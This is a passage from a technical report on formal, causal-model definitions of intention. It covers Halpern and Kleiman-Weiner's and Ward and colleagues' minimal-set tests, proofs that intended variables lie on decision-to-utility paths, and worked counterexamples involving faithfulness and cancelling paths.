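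In the plane case, guaranteeing the deaths makes going shopping worth −49, so the owner does not intend them. Courts have good reason not to rely on this separation between intended results and side effects. Ashton points out that if they did, anyone accused of a crime could describe the criminal result as a side effect. English law therefore recognises *oblique intent*, which allows a jury to find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew it was.

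Ashton adds oblique intent to both formal definitions. Given that the agent intends some result, a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the intended result occurs. The second condition matters when the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will probably survive but will certainly die if the owner succeeds in collecting the insurance. Neither condition uses the agent's utilities or a minimal set, so they identify only what the agent could expect, not the agent's reasons.

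### What people say about intentions

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested a model of how people judge intentions and moral permissibility. They recruited 100 participants through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. In every story, a man named Hank threw a switch that diverted a trolley from a main track to an ordinary side track. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. The researchers used the 11 combinations in which at least one track had a single person. Participants answered yes or no to three questions:

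- Was it morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch?
- Did he throw it in order to kill those on the side track?
- Did he throw it in order not to kill those on the main track?

They also moved a slider to show whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

In all 11 cases, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted in order to save people than that he acted in order to kill, although throwing the switch did both. They were most likely to say he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, and when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They found the action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer.

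The model predicts these answers by inferring what Hank wants. It starts with a small probability that he wants people dead and a probability of 0.55 that he follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. It assumes he chose rationally and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If he sacrifices two strangers to save one person, a wish to kill becomes a likely explanation, though family loyalty explains the choice just as well if that person is his brother. For permissibility, the model gives a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

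This is good evidence that people infer intentions from choices by assuming that the chooser is rational. It is weaker evidence for the definition of intention, because every story had the same causal structure. The answers differed because of what Hank might want, not because of which variables belonged to a minimal set. Causal structure does matter for the loop track, but the evidence there comes from earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible than on a side track. The number of lives is the same in both cases, so an intention to hit the man could explain the difference.

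The 2015 definition also applies to plans. Suppose one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but someone who plans to throw the second switch too intends to save everyone. The researchers expected people to find this plan permissible, but left testing that prediction for later.

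### Which outcome, and in which settings?

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat a cancer that would otherwise be fatal, and the patient dies from the operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. To say which value of a variable an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* O = o by doing a if

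- the agent intends to affect O by doing a,
- O = o is a possible result of a, and
- no other possible result for O under a has a higher expected utility.

The last condition picks out survival for the surgeon, but it gives stranger results when luck plays a large part. Under it, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, although most of us would say the buyer only hopes to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice this, and suggest that for hopes one might count all reasonably good outcomes rather than only the best.

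Ward and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental. Their example is a system that recommends videos and gains utility when a user watches. It can tell whether an awake user wants comedy or drama, but it shows addictive videos, which every awake user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The system doesn't control this, but it counts as watching. To add numbers, suppose the user wants comedy with probability 0.4, wants drama with probability 0.4, and is asleep with probability 0.2. An awake user watches for one hour, a sleeping user leaves the app on for eight, and the system's utility is the number of hours watched.

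The best possible result is eight hours. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, the system therefore intends to bring about eight hours of viewing, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the one hour that its choice of videos produces. Ward and colleagues object to both conclusions. Counting all reasonably good results, not just the best, would fix only one of them, because the one hour might then count as intended but the eight hours still would.

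Their remedy is to hold a variable only in some settings. A *contextual intervention* replaces a variable's equation in a chosen set of settings and leaves it alone in the others. An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of O in a setting e if there is a set Y of variables that contains O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that

1. e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O,
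2. some alternative policy in the reference set becomes at least as good as π if each variable in Y takes, in its chosen settings only, the value that π would give it, and
3. condition 2 fails if we remove any variables from Y or any settings from the chosen sets.

Suppose the video system's alternative is to show awake users the genre they do not want, so they watch nothing. The actual policy yields an average of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2·8 = 2.4 hours of viewing.

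| Settings in which we hold viewing time as under the actual policy | Average hours under the alternative | At least 2.4? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6 | no |
| asleep | 1.6 | no |
| wants comedy | 2.0 | no |
| wants comedy, wants drama | 2.4 | yes |
| all three | 2.4 | yes |

The minimal set contains the two settings in which the user is awake, so the system intentionally causes viewing in those settings but not when the user is asleep. Minimality also gives the correct result in the surgeon's case, without a rule about the best outcome. To make withholding surgery as good as operating, we need to guarantee the patient's survival only in settings where the operation would have succeeded. The minimal set therefore excludes settings in which the patient dies, and the surgeon never intentionally causes the death.

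The new definition is close to the old one. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable, it intentionally causes the variable's outcome in at least one setting. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to utility, and that the decision must be an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model.

Requiring a minimal set of settings creates a new difficulty when the action has a cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance of rain on the day Bob burns his garage, and rain affects neither the fire nor the insurance. The payment is worth 10 to Bob, and burning the garage is worth 9 after its cost. If the payment were guaranteed only on dry days, not burning would be worth 0.95·10 = 9.5, which is more than 9. Guaranteeing it on rainy days too is therefore unnecessary, and guaranteeing it only on rainy days would yield 0.5, which is too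 little. The minimal set thus excludes rainy days, so if it happens to rain, Bob does not count as intentionally causing the insurer to pay, even though he burned the garage to get the payment.

In Ward and colleagues' version of the story, burning has no cost and so is worth 10. The problem disappears because 9.5 is not enough. With a cost of 1, the problem affects any setting in which the payment contributes no more than 1 to Bob's expected utility. Treating settings that differ only in irrelevant ways as a single setting would solve the problem with the rain. It would not help if there were a 5% chance that the insurer paid 12 instead of 10, because Bob would then intentionally cause the usual payment but not the larger one.

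### Agents who do not maximise utility

All these definitions assume that the agent prefers the chosen action to the alternatives. Suppose lung damage lowers a smoker's utility by 8 instead of 3. Smoking then has a utility of 5 − 8 = −3, and quitting is better even if we guarantee nothing. The empty set meets the first condition, so no other set can be minimal, and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the smoker intends nothing. Yet someone who smokes against their better judgement is still smoking for the pleasure. The smoker also intends nothing under this definition if smoking and quitting are equally good, because quitting again needs no guarantee.

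Compagno objects to this assumption on principle. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he argues that we should discover intentions from what people do, and that we can ask whether they chose well only once we know their real reasons. Defenders of the formal definitions could reply that the smoker's utilities when lighting up must have favoured smoking. That reply saves the definition, but only by inferring the utilities from the choice they are meant to explain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves concede that people do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. They suggest trying other rules, such as choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome.

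The smoker's case is easier if we ask what the person would do rather than what would be best for them. If a smoker would give up cigarettes that gave no pleasure, then they smoke for pleasure, whatever the utilities. A later section describes a behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition that works this way.

The philosopher Antony Duff proposed a legal definition of intention in 1990 that also does not require maximisation. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Duff holds that a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The weak-willed smoker meets all three conditions. The hard part is defining "because", which the tests with minimal sets are meant to make precise.

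*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers still have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. It proposes an *intention quotient*, which measures how close a policy comes to maximising the chance of reaching a goal. The quotient is useful when the agent's utilities are unknown, but by itself it cannot separate aims from side effects. For example, burning the garage maximises both the chance that the insurer pays and the chance that Alice loses her car.

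*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward and colleagues' definition of intent to the design of an algorithm. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This means comparing the design with alternative designs according to the designer's preferences. A minimal set found this way would show why someone built the system as they did, but the trained system might act for different reasons.

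## Why must every member lie on a path from the decision to the outcome?

Suppose sunshine on the day of the fire is worth 20 to Bob, and let S be 1 if the sun shines that day, which happens with probability one half whatever he does. His utility is now 10·I − D + 20·S, so burning the garage is worth 9 + 10 = 19 on average and leaving it alone is worth 10. Sunshine matters more to Bob than the insurance money, but nobody would say that he burned his garage to get sunshine, because the fire does not influence the weather. He also did not burn it to destroy Alice's car, because although the fire influences the car, the car makes no difference to him.

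In the graph, no directed path leads from the decision to the sunshine, and none leads from the car to Bob's utility. The payment lies on a directed path from the decision to utility, D → I → U. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable, a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. This follows from minimality, because a variable with no path from the decision or no path to utility can be dropped from the set.

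### The removal step

EU(a′; Y) is the expected utility of an alternative a′ when the variables in Y are held as they would be under the chosen action a. Y passes the test for an agent's reasons if EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; Y).

Take any member X of Y, and let R be the rest of the set. Suppose that once we hold R, holding X as well makes no difference to the agent's utility in any setting. Then

EU(a′; Y) = EU(a′; R).

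If Y passes, EU(a) is no greater than the left-hand side, and therefore no greater than the right-hand side. R then passes too, so Y is not minimal.

This argument holds even though the test is not monotone, as we saw with the tenant with the garden and the balcony. We assume only that one particular smaller set passes, not that larger sets do. The number of alternatives in the reference set doesn't matter either, because the alternative that made Y pass also makes R pass.

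Holding X fixed makes no difference if X would have had the same value anyway. Bonet (2013) calls this principle *composition* in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* and takes it from earlier work by Galles and Pearl. If X already equals x, replacing its equation with X = x leaves every other variable unchanged, because the old values still satisfy all the equations and the equations have only one solution. Holding X fixed also makes no difference if X has no influence on utility. The first condition is met when there is no path from the decision to X, and the second when there is no path from X to utility.

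### When no path leads from the decision

Suppose the graph has no directed path from D to X. The value of X depends on its background factors and its direct causes, whose values depend on their own causes, and so on. D is not among any of these causes, so in any given setting X has the same value under a and a′.

The argument is still incomplete, because we also hold the other members of Y, and holding an ancestor of X might change X. Suppose air pressure P determines whether the sun shines, S, and Y is {I, P, S}. Holding P at an arbitrary value might change S. But P, like S, has no path from the decision, since any path to P would continue to S. P therefore has the same value under both actions, and we hold it at that value. The same is true of every ancestor of X, and members of Y that are not ancestors of X cannot affect it. So when we hold the rest of Y, X already has the value we would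 give it, and by composition we can leave it out.

### When no path leads to the outcome

Suppose instead that no directed path leads from X to U, or to any utility variable if the model has several. An intervention on X can change only variables downstream of X, so holding X fixed has no effect on utility, whatever else we hold fixed.

The garage illustrates both cases:

| Variables held as under burning | Value of not burning | At least 19? |
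|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | no |
| sunshine | 10 | no |
| car | 10 | no |
| payment | 20 | yes |
| payment and sunshine | 20 | yes |
| payment and car | 20 | yes |

Adding the sunshine or the car never changes the value in the middle column, so neither can belong to a minimal set.

Every member X of a minimal set therefore has a directed path from the decision D and a directed path to the utility U. In an acyclic graph, these paths share only X, because any other shared variable would be both upstream and downstream of X. Joining them at X gives a single directed path from D to U.

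Ward and colleagues' proof has the same two cases. For the path from the decision, they show that X has the same value under the chosen policy and the alternative, and conclude that removing X from Y leaves expected utility unchanged. They check this only for X by itself, so the proof also needs the point about ancestors when Y contains ancestors of X. Their one-sentence argument for the path to utility is that X does not influence U. Their definition lets us hold each variable fixed in only some settings, but the argument still works because it considers one setting at a time.

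In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had already applied the two cases to single variables rather than minimal sets. They replace X with the value it would have had under a different decision and check whether expected utility changes. It stays the same if there is no causal path from the decision to X, because the replacement is the value X already had, or if there is no causal path from X to utility, because changing X then has no effect on utility.

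### Other kinds of fixing need only one of the paths

Sunshine also drops out of a minimal set under Heckerman and Shachter's definition of fixing, because it is the same under every act. But the car can stay because it reveals what Bob did, even though no path leads from C to U. The definition doesn't force the car to take a value, so the car can't be excluded on the grounds that holding it at a value has no effect.

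The reverse happens if fixing means forcing variables to values that guarantee the outcome. Forcing D and S to 1 guarantees that Bob's utility is 29, and neither is enough alone. Sunshine belongs to this minimal set, although no path leads to it from the decision, because we are now forcing it to be sunny instead of leaving the weather as it was. The car can never belong to such a set. A similar condition applies to the minimal intervention sets described in a later section. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) proves that a set is a minimal intervention set exactly when every member is still an ancestor of the outcome after we delete all arrows into the set.

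The test for an agent's reasons requires both paths because it compares actions, as Heckerman and Shachter do, but also uses interventions. It can therefore exclude both the sunshine and the car.

### Dropping variables from a candidate cause

Actual causes obey a related rule. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, study the 2001 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. They call a set of events a *weak cause* if it meets AC1 and AC2, whether or not it is minimal. Let X₀ be one of several variables in a candidate cause, and suppose the candidate gives X₀ the value it actually had. They prove two theorems:

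- If no directed path leads from X₀ to a variable in the effect, the candidate is a weak cause exactly when it is one without X₀.
- If every directed path from X₀ to the effect contains another member of the candidate, the same is true.

We can drop the throw from the candidate "Suzy threw and her rock hit the bottle" because every path from her throw to the shattering goes through the hit. Under AC2, we set both variables together, either to their actual values or to alternatives. Once we have set whether the rock hits, setting whether Suzy throws has no further effect on the bottle. So if the pair satisfies AC2, the hit alone does too. Suzy's throw can still be a cause on its own.

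The condition about actual values is needed because of AC1. If nobody sneezed, "Suzy threw and somebody sneezed" is false, so it cannot be a cause of anything. "Suzy threw" alone is a cause, so removing the sneeze changes whether the candidate is a cause, even though sneezing has no path to the bottle.

Both theorems concern paths to the effect, but neither includes a decision, so they don't cover the path from it. Halpern and Pearl prove a result about both ends of the path, with the cause in place of the decision. Their older definitions divide the variables into those we hold fixed and those we leave free to respond, and they call a minimal set of free variables an *active causal process*. Every variable in such a process lies on a directed path from the cause to the effect. If a free variable would keep its original value during the test, or has no path to the effect, we can hold it fixed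 at its original value and the test still succeeds. This leaves a smaller set of free variables, so a minimal set contains no such variables.

When Billy's throw is held at 0, the process for Suzy's throw consists of her throw, her rock hitting, and the shattering. The variable for Billy's rock hitting is not part of this process, because it stays at 0 throughout if Billy doesn't throw.

### A path that avoids the other members

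Eiter and Lukasiewicz's second theorem suggests that the path theorem can be strengthened. Each member needs at least one path to the outcome that avoids all the other members, since we are already holding those fixed.

Carey and colleagues call X *causally irrelevant* to Y given a set Z if changing X never changes Y while Z is held fixed at any values, in any setting and whatever other variables we also hold fixed. They state that this is the case whenever every directed path from X to Y contains a member of Z. The proof resembles that of Heckerman and Shachter's blocking theorem. If Y changed, we could trace the change back to X along a path that avoids Z.

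Now let Y be a minimal set whose members we hold in every setting. Let X be one of them and R the rest.

1. Suppose every directed path from D to X contains a member of R. With R held at its values under a, the decision is irrelevant to X, so X has the same value under a′ as under a. Holding R at these values while the agent does a changes nothing, by composition. X therefore already has the value that a would give it, and we need not hold it.
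2. Suppose every directed path from X to utility contains a member of R. With R held, X is irrelevant to utility, so again we need not hold it.

Either way, R passes without X, which contradicts minimality. So each member has a directed path from the decision D and a directed path to the utility U, both avoiding all other members. Equivalently, each member lies on a directed path from D to U that contains no other member.

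For the student who studies for an exam, every path from studying to the job runs through the grades, so the grades and the job cannot both be in the same minimal set. Louis's two victims can both be in one, because the bomb kills each independently and each death contributes separately to his utility.

The result also shows why the student's case improved when Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added a variable for her sense of accomplishment. The path from studying runs through the grades, then splits into one branch to the accomplishment and another to the job. The accomplishment and the job each lie on a path that avoids the other. This isn't true of the grades and the job, because the path to the job runs through the grades.

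An agent can still intend more than one step of a plan. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must acquire beans and operate an espresso machine to fetch coffee. If each step brings about the next and only the coffee has value, then doing nothing would be just as good as acting once any one step was guaranteed. Each step is therefore a minimal set by itself, and the robot intends them all. The stronger theorem excludes only a minimal set that contains two of the steps.

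### When variables are held only in some settings

The stronger theorem assumed that we hold all the members in every setting. The theorem can fail under Ward and colleagues' definition, which allows a different choice of settings for each variable. The example below is a worked check, not a published result.

Let D → Z → X → U be a chain in which each variable copies the one before it. There are two equally likely settings, and the equations are the same in both. The agent chooses D = 1 over D = 0, which gives a utility of 1. We hold Z at 1 only in setting 1, and X at 1 only in setting 2.

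| Held at 1 | U in setting 1 | U in setting 2 | Average under D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z in setting 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| X in setting 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Z in setting 1, X in setting 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row reaches 1, so we cannot remove either variable or either setting. The pair is therefore minimal, even though every path from Z to U contains X and every path from D to X contains Z. Neither variable makes the other redundant, because we never hold both at once. In setting 1, X is free and passes on the value of Z, while in setting 2, Z is free and X does not depend on it.

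This can affect what we say about real intentions. If there is a 7% chance of rain on the day of the exam, and the rain affects nothing, studying is still worth 19. If we guarantee the grades on dry days and only the job on rainy days, not studying is worth 0.93·20 + 0.07·10 = 19.3, which is enough because it exceeds 19. Without the guaranteed job it is worth 18.6, and without the guaranteed grades 0.7, so we need both. The student therefore counts as intentionally causing herself to get the job if it rains, but not if it stays dry. Guaranteeing the job on dry days and the grades on rainy days would make not studying worth only 10.7.

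One might avoid this by reading Ward and colleagues' minimality condition more strictly, so that a smaller set of variables must fail for every choice of settings, including settings that the original choice left out. On that reading, the grades pass alone when held in all weathers, which rules out the pair. Likewise, Z passes alone when held in both settings, which rules out {Z, X}.

But even the stricter reading does not rescue the stronger theorem. Suppose the student enjoys studying, which now adds 0.5 instead of subtracting 1. In half of the settings good grades are worth 4 to her and the job is worth nothing. In the other half the job is worth 4 and the grades are worth −2, because they make her brother jealous. Studying is worth ½·4 + ½·(4 − 2) + 0.5 = 3.5. When she does not study:

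- the grades alone are worth at most 3, if we guarantee them in all settings
- the job alone is worth at most 2
- the grades where they are valuable, with the job where it is valuable, are worth 4

Only the combination reaches 3.5. It is minimal on either reading, and every path from studying to the job still runs through the grades.

A version of the claim still holds for each setting separately. The variables that we hold in one setting act like an ordinary fixing set. If the others intercept every path from the decision to X, or every path from X to utility, we can stop holding X in that setting without changing anything, so the choice of settings was not minimal. A member therefore needs paths that avoid whatever else we hold in the same setting, but these paths may pass through variables that we hold only in other settings. The original theorem, which requires only a path from the decision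 and a path to utility, holds in every version.

### What the proof assumes

Members must lie on a path from the decision only because we hold variables at the values that the chosen action would give them. Suppose we instead guaranteed good weather, whatever weather Bob would have had. Not burning would then be worth 20, more than the 19 for burning, and we would have to conclude that he burned his garage to get good weather. Carey and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of incentives for a similar reason. Under that definition, an agent had an incentive concerning any variable that it would gain from being able to set freely. A chess-playing program therefore always had an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

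The graph must also contain an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In a variation on Heckerman and Shachter's coin bet, a winning bet pays 1 only if the coin lands heads, so betting heads is worth ½ and betting tails is worth nothing. If we hold winning as it would be under a bet on heads, a bet on tails is also worth ½, so the gambler bets heads in order to win. A modeller who leaves out the coin and draws arrows only where probabilities change would again omit the arrow from the bet to winning. Winning would then have no path from the decision, and the theorem would seem to have a counterexample. Unnecessary arrows are less harmful. They create extra paths, so the theorem excludes fewer variables, but its exclusions are still correct.

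Ward and colleagues also assume that the background factors are probabilistically independent of one another. Their proof needs this assumption because it uses *d-separation*, a way of reading independences from a graph. The proof by removal doesn't need it, because it compares two actions within the same setting and uses probabilities only to average over settings at the end. Bonet's models have a single background variable that may affect everything else, and he still proves that if changing X alters Y while we hold Z fixed, some directed path from X to Y avoids Z. In the gambler's case, the coin influences both whether the bet wins and what it pays, so the background factors are not independent, but the theorem still holds once the modeller draws the missing arrow.

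Finally, the model has to be acyclic, or at least have equations with exactly one solution in every setting and under every intervention. Halpern and Pearl point out that equations with loops may have several solutions in one setting, or none, so there may be no single value that X would have had. Bonet's results cover models with loops that meet the one-solution condition. For these models, the removal step still shows that each member has a path from the decision and a path to utility, but the two paths may overlap. If D affects Z, Z and X affect each other, and only Z affects U, then both of X's paths go through Z, and any path from D to U through X must visit Z twice.

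## Does a path mean that the decision made a difference?

A missing path proves that an agent did not intend an outcome, but a path does not prove that the agent did intend it. Suppose Bob is sorry about Alice's car, so losing it lowers his utility by 2, and the fire also warms his hands (W), which raises his utility by 0.5. His utility is now 10·I − 2·C + 0.5·W − D. The graph has three directed paths of the same shape, D → I → U, D → C → U and D → W → U.

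Burning the garage gives Bob a utility of 10 − 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 7.5. Not burning it gives him 10 if we guarantee the payment, −2 if we guarantee the wrecked car, 0.5 if we guarantee the warmth, and −1.5 if we guarantee both the car and the warmth. The payment passes the test alone, and no set without the payment passes. So the car and the warmth each lie on a path from the decision to utility but belong to no minimal set. Bob dislikes losing the car, and the warmth adds too little utility to matter.

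If we swap two numbers, so that destroying the car is worth 10 to Bob and the payment is worth −2, the graph stays the same, but he now burns the garage to destroy the car.

### What the graph leaves open

Ward and colleagues prove a converse to their path theorem. If a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, then there are equations and probabilities for that graph under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of X. They construct them as follows:

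1. Pick a highest and a lowest value for each variable on the path.
2. Let each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that it is highest when its predecessor is highest and lowest when its predecessor is lowest. Any other utility variables are constant.
3. Let the agent choose the highest value of D, and let every alternative policy choose the lowest.

The chosen policy gives the highest utility and the alternatives give the lowest. If we hold X at its highest value, every later variable on the path also takes its highest value, so an alternative becomes as good as the chosen policy. The alternative is worse when we hold nothing fixed, so {X} is a minimal set.

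This result makes the path criterion *complete*, meaning that no test that uses only the arrows can safely exclude more variables. Any variable with a path that such a test excluded would be intended under some equations. But the theorem does not show that it is intended under the actual equations. Everitt and colleagues, who prove a similar theorem about incentives to control a variable, make this distinction by saying that a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. They consider it a strength that such conclusions can be reached without numbers, and a weakness that the conclusions cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

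The construction also means that every arrow off the path has no effect, because the copying equations ignore all other direct causes. The framework allows this, since an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. But even if every arrow has to matter for some values of the other variables, a path does not guarantee that the decision changes anything.

### Two paths that cancel

The following example was worked out for this report and is not a published counterexample. Nora can order a book (D = 1) or not (D = 0). The shop sends a parcel (Z = 1) exactly when she orders, so Z = D. A computer raises a flag (X = 1) if D and Z differ, and otherwise raises none (X = 0). A courier takes back any flagged parcel, so Nora's utility is U = 1 if the shop sends a parcel and there is no flag, and U = 0 otherwise.

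If Nora orders, then Z = 1, X = 0 and U = 1. If she does not, all three are 0. So the flag stays down either way, although two paths lead from her decision to the flag, D → X and D → Z → X. Changing only the order or only the parcel would raise the flag, but her decision changes both, and the effects cancel.

To find her reason for ordering, we suppose that she does not order, but we hold some variables at the values they would have if she did.

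| Held | Z | X | U if Nora does not order |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = 1 and X = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordering is worth 1, so only the last row passes and {Z, X} is a minimal set. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Nora intentionally causes the flag to stay down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test selects the same set, so by their definition she intends to affect the flag.

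Ward and colleagues state as a corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where every policy would produce it. Nora's flag is a counterexample. The corollary has the same wording in the preprint and the 2024 AAMAS proceedings. Ward and colleagues use it to argue against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition in the case of the video system and the sleeping user.

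A narrower claim is true. Suppose that in some setting X would have the same value under every policy, and we hold nothing upstream of X that the decision would have changed. Then X already has the value we would hold it at, so a minimal set does not hold X in that setting. The claim applies to every minimal set with a single member, including the one for the video system, so Ward and colleagues are still right about the sleeping user.

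Most people would say that Nora ordered the book to get the book, but whether the definition also counts her as intending the flag to stay down depends on her preferences. Suppose the book is worth 10 to her, filling in the order form subtracts 1, and a flag no longer means losing the parcel, only a phone call that subtracts 3. Ordering is then worth 9. If the parcel were coming anyway, not ordering would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, so she would still fill in the form to avoid the call. If the call subtracted only 0.5, not ordering would be worth 9.5, so the parcel alone would satisfy the definition and the flag would drop out of the minimal set. The result therefore depends on how she would act if an unordered parcel were on its way, although no such parcel was.

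### An actual cause that changes nothing

The corollary was supposed to follow from a theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues reason that if no other decision would change the outcome, the decision cannot be an actual cause. This holds for but-for causes, but not for all actual causes. Suzy's throw was an actual cause even though the bottle would have broken without it.

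Nora's order passes in the same way. If we hold the parcel at its actual value, Z = 1, and change her decision to D = 0, the flag goes up. So her order is an actual cause of the flag staying down under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, which Ward and colleagues use. The theorem gives the right answer here, but its printed proof fails. The proof uses an empty witness set and relies on the claim that the alternative policy alone must change the outcome, since otherwise the set would not be minimal. That claim is false in Nora's case, where the set is minimal and the alternative policy alone leaves the outcome unchanged.

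Using a different witness set fixes the proof. Suppose that an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of X in setting e, and that the definition's conditions hold for the alternative policy π′.

1. Let R contain the other members of the minimal set that we hold in e. The decision is not in R, because holding it would already give X the value it has under π.
2. Replace π by π′ in e, and hold R at the values it has under π. If X kept its value under π, then by composition we would not need to hold X in e, which contradicts minimality. So X takes a different value.
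3. The agent followed π, so the values at which we hold R are the actual ones. Changing the decision to the one that π′ makes in e therefore changes X while R stays as it was. This is what AC2 requires, with R as the witness set. (If R contains something the agent observes before deciding, its value is the same under both policies, so holding it does not affect the decision.)
4. AC1 holds because the decision and the outcome both occur under π. AC3 holds because the only smaller candidate is the empty set, and holding variables at their actual values changes nothing by itself.

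If the intended outcome involves several variables, applying the argument to one of them is enough. The argument does not require the background factors to be independent, although Ward and colleagues assume this for the theorem too. The argument supports their claim that agents intend only what they believe they cause, if "cause" means actual cause. An agent can still intend an outcome that it knows would have happened anyway.

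### When is it safe to assume that paths do not cancel?

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually rule out cancellation by assuming *faithfulness*. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines this as the assumption that every conditional independence in the probabilities follows from the graph. Heckerman and Shachter made the same assumption when they required a diagram to be a D-map. If faithfulness holds, a directed path from D to X implies that the probabilities for X depend on D.

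Nora's flag violates faithfulness because it never goes up, which makes it independent of her orders. A researcher who assumed faithfulness and studied her order history would draw no arrow into X, and would wrongly conclude from the path theorem that X belongs to no minimal set.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Suppose X₂ = a·X₁ plus noise, and X₃ = b·X₁ + c·X₂ plus noise. Raising X₁ by one unit changes X₃ by b + a·c on average. If a = 2 and c = 3, the two paths from X₁ to X₃ cancel only when b is exactly −6, and a coefficient drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of equalling −6.

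Paths are more likely to nearly cancel than to cancel exactly. If b = −5.9, the remaining effect is 0.1, which a small sample may not reveal. For this reason, *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a stronger assumption, that variables connected in the graph have a correlation above some threshold. According to *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), it is less clear how to measure the degree of cancellation in non-linear models.

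Even an exact cancellation may not be detectable from data. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses Hesslow's (1976) example, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancies, which also cause thrombosis. Suppose that among 10,000 women the pills cause three cases and prevent three. Pills and thrombosis are then independent overall, but dependent once we know who was pregnant. The same pattern would arise if pills and thrombosis were separate causes of pregnancy and neither affected the other. Tests of independence cannot distinguish the two causal graphs, so someone has to rule out the second graph on medical grounds.

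The argument from coincidence fails when someone designs a system so that effects cancel. The shop's computer is meant to raise no flag when orders and parcels match. An emissions cap works similarly. If a firm pollutes less and sells its spare permits, the buyer pollutes more, and total pollution stays at the cap. Suppose the firm wants the money from the permits but also wants the total to stay within the cap. If it sold permits without polluting less, the total would exceed the cap, so the total can belong to a minimal set alongside the sale, just as the flag does alongside the parcel. The verdict sounds more natural here, since the firm does cut its pollution in order to sell permits without breaching the cap.

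Cancellation also occurs in living cells and other systems that settle into an equilibrium. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds to a lasting change in a stimulus and then returns to its original value. They show that this can lead algorithms to draw arrows in misleading directions, and apply their method to a protein signalling pathway. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) examines systems that break faithfulness robustly. It reports that the data from each system are faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one, so a statistical check for faithfulness can miss the problem.

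Faithfulness can also fail without opposing paths. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a test suite for methods that infer causes from time series, lists deterministic relationships and "exclusive or" links as sources of failure. Nora's model has both. The copying equations in Ward and colleagues' completeness proof also break faithfulness, because once we know D, we know every variable on the path, and none of them carries further information about the next. Full faithfulness is therefore too strong an assumption for models like these, but to read an effect from a path, we need only the narrower assumption that changing the decision changes the variable.

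Even that assumption has to hold in the particular setting, not just on average. Suppose 5% of the parcels Nora orders get lost, and a lost parcel raises the flag. The flag now depends on her decision, since it goes up with probability 0.05 if she orders and never if she does not. Ordering is worth 0.95. In the settings where no parcel gets lost, we must still hold both the parcel and the flag fixed to make not ordering as good. But the flag stays down under both decisions in those settings, so the corollary still fails.

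Heckerman and Shachter also describe how to avoid the assumption by considering more decisions. A *set decision* for a variable lets someone force it to any value or leave it alone. If someone can force the shop to send a parcel, the flag can go up even if Nora doesn't order. With respect to both decisions, {D, Z} is a set of causes of X. Heckerman and Shachter prove more generally that if a causal influence diagram has no superfluous arrows, and there is a set decision for each chance variable with an arrow into x, then the direct causes shown in the graph are causes of x by their definition. The drawback is that the answer now concerns decisions that Nora does not have.

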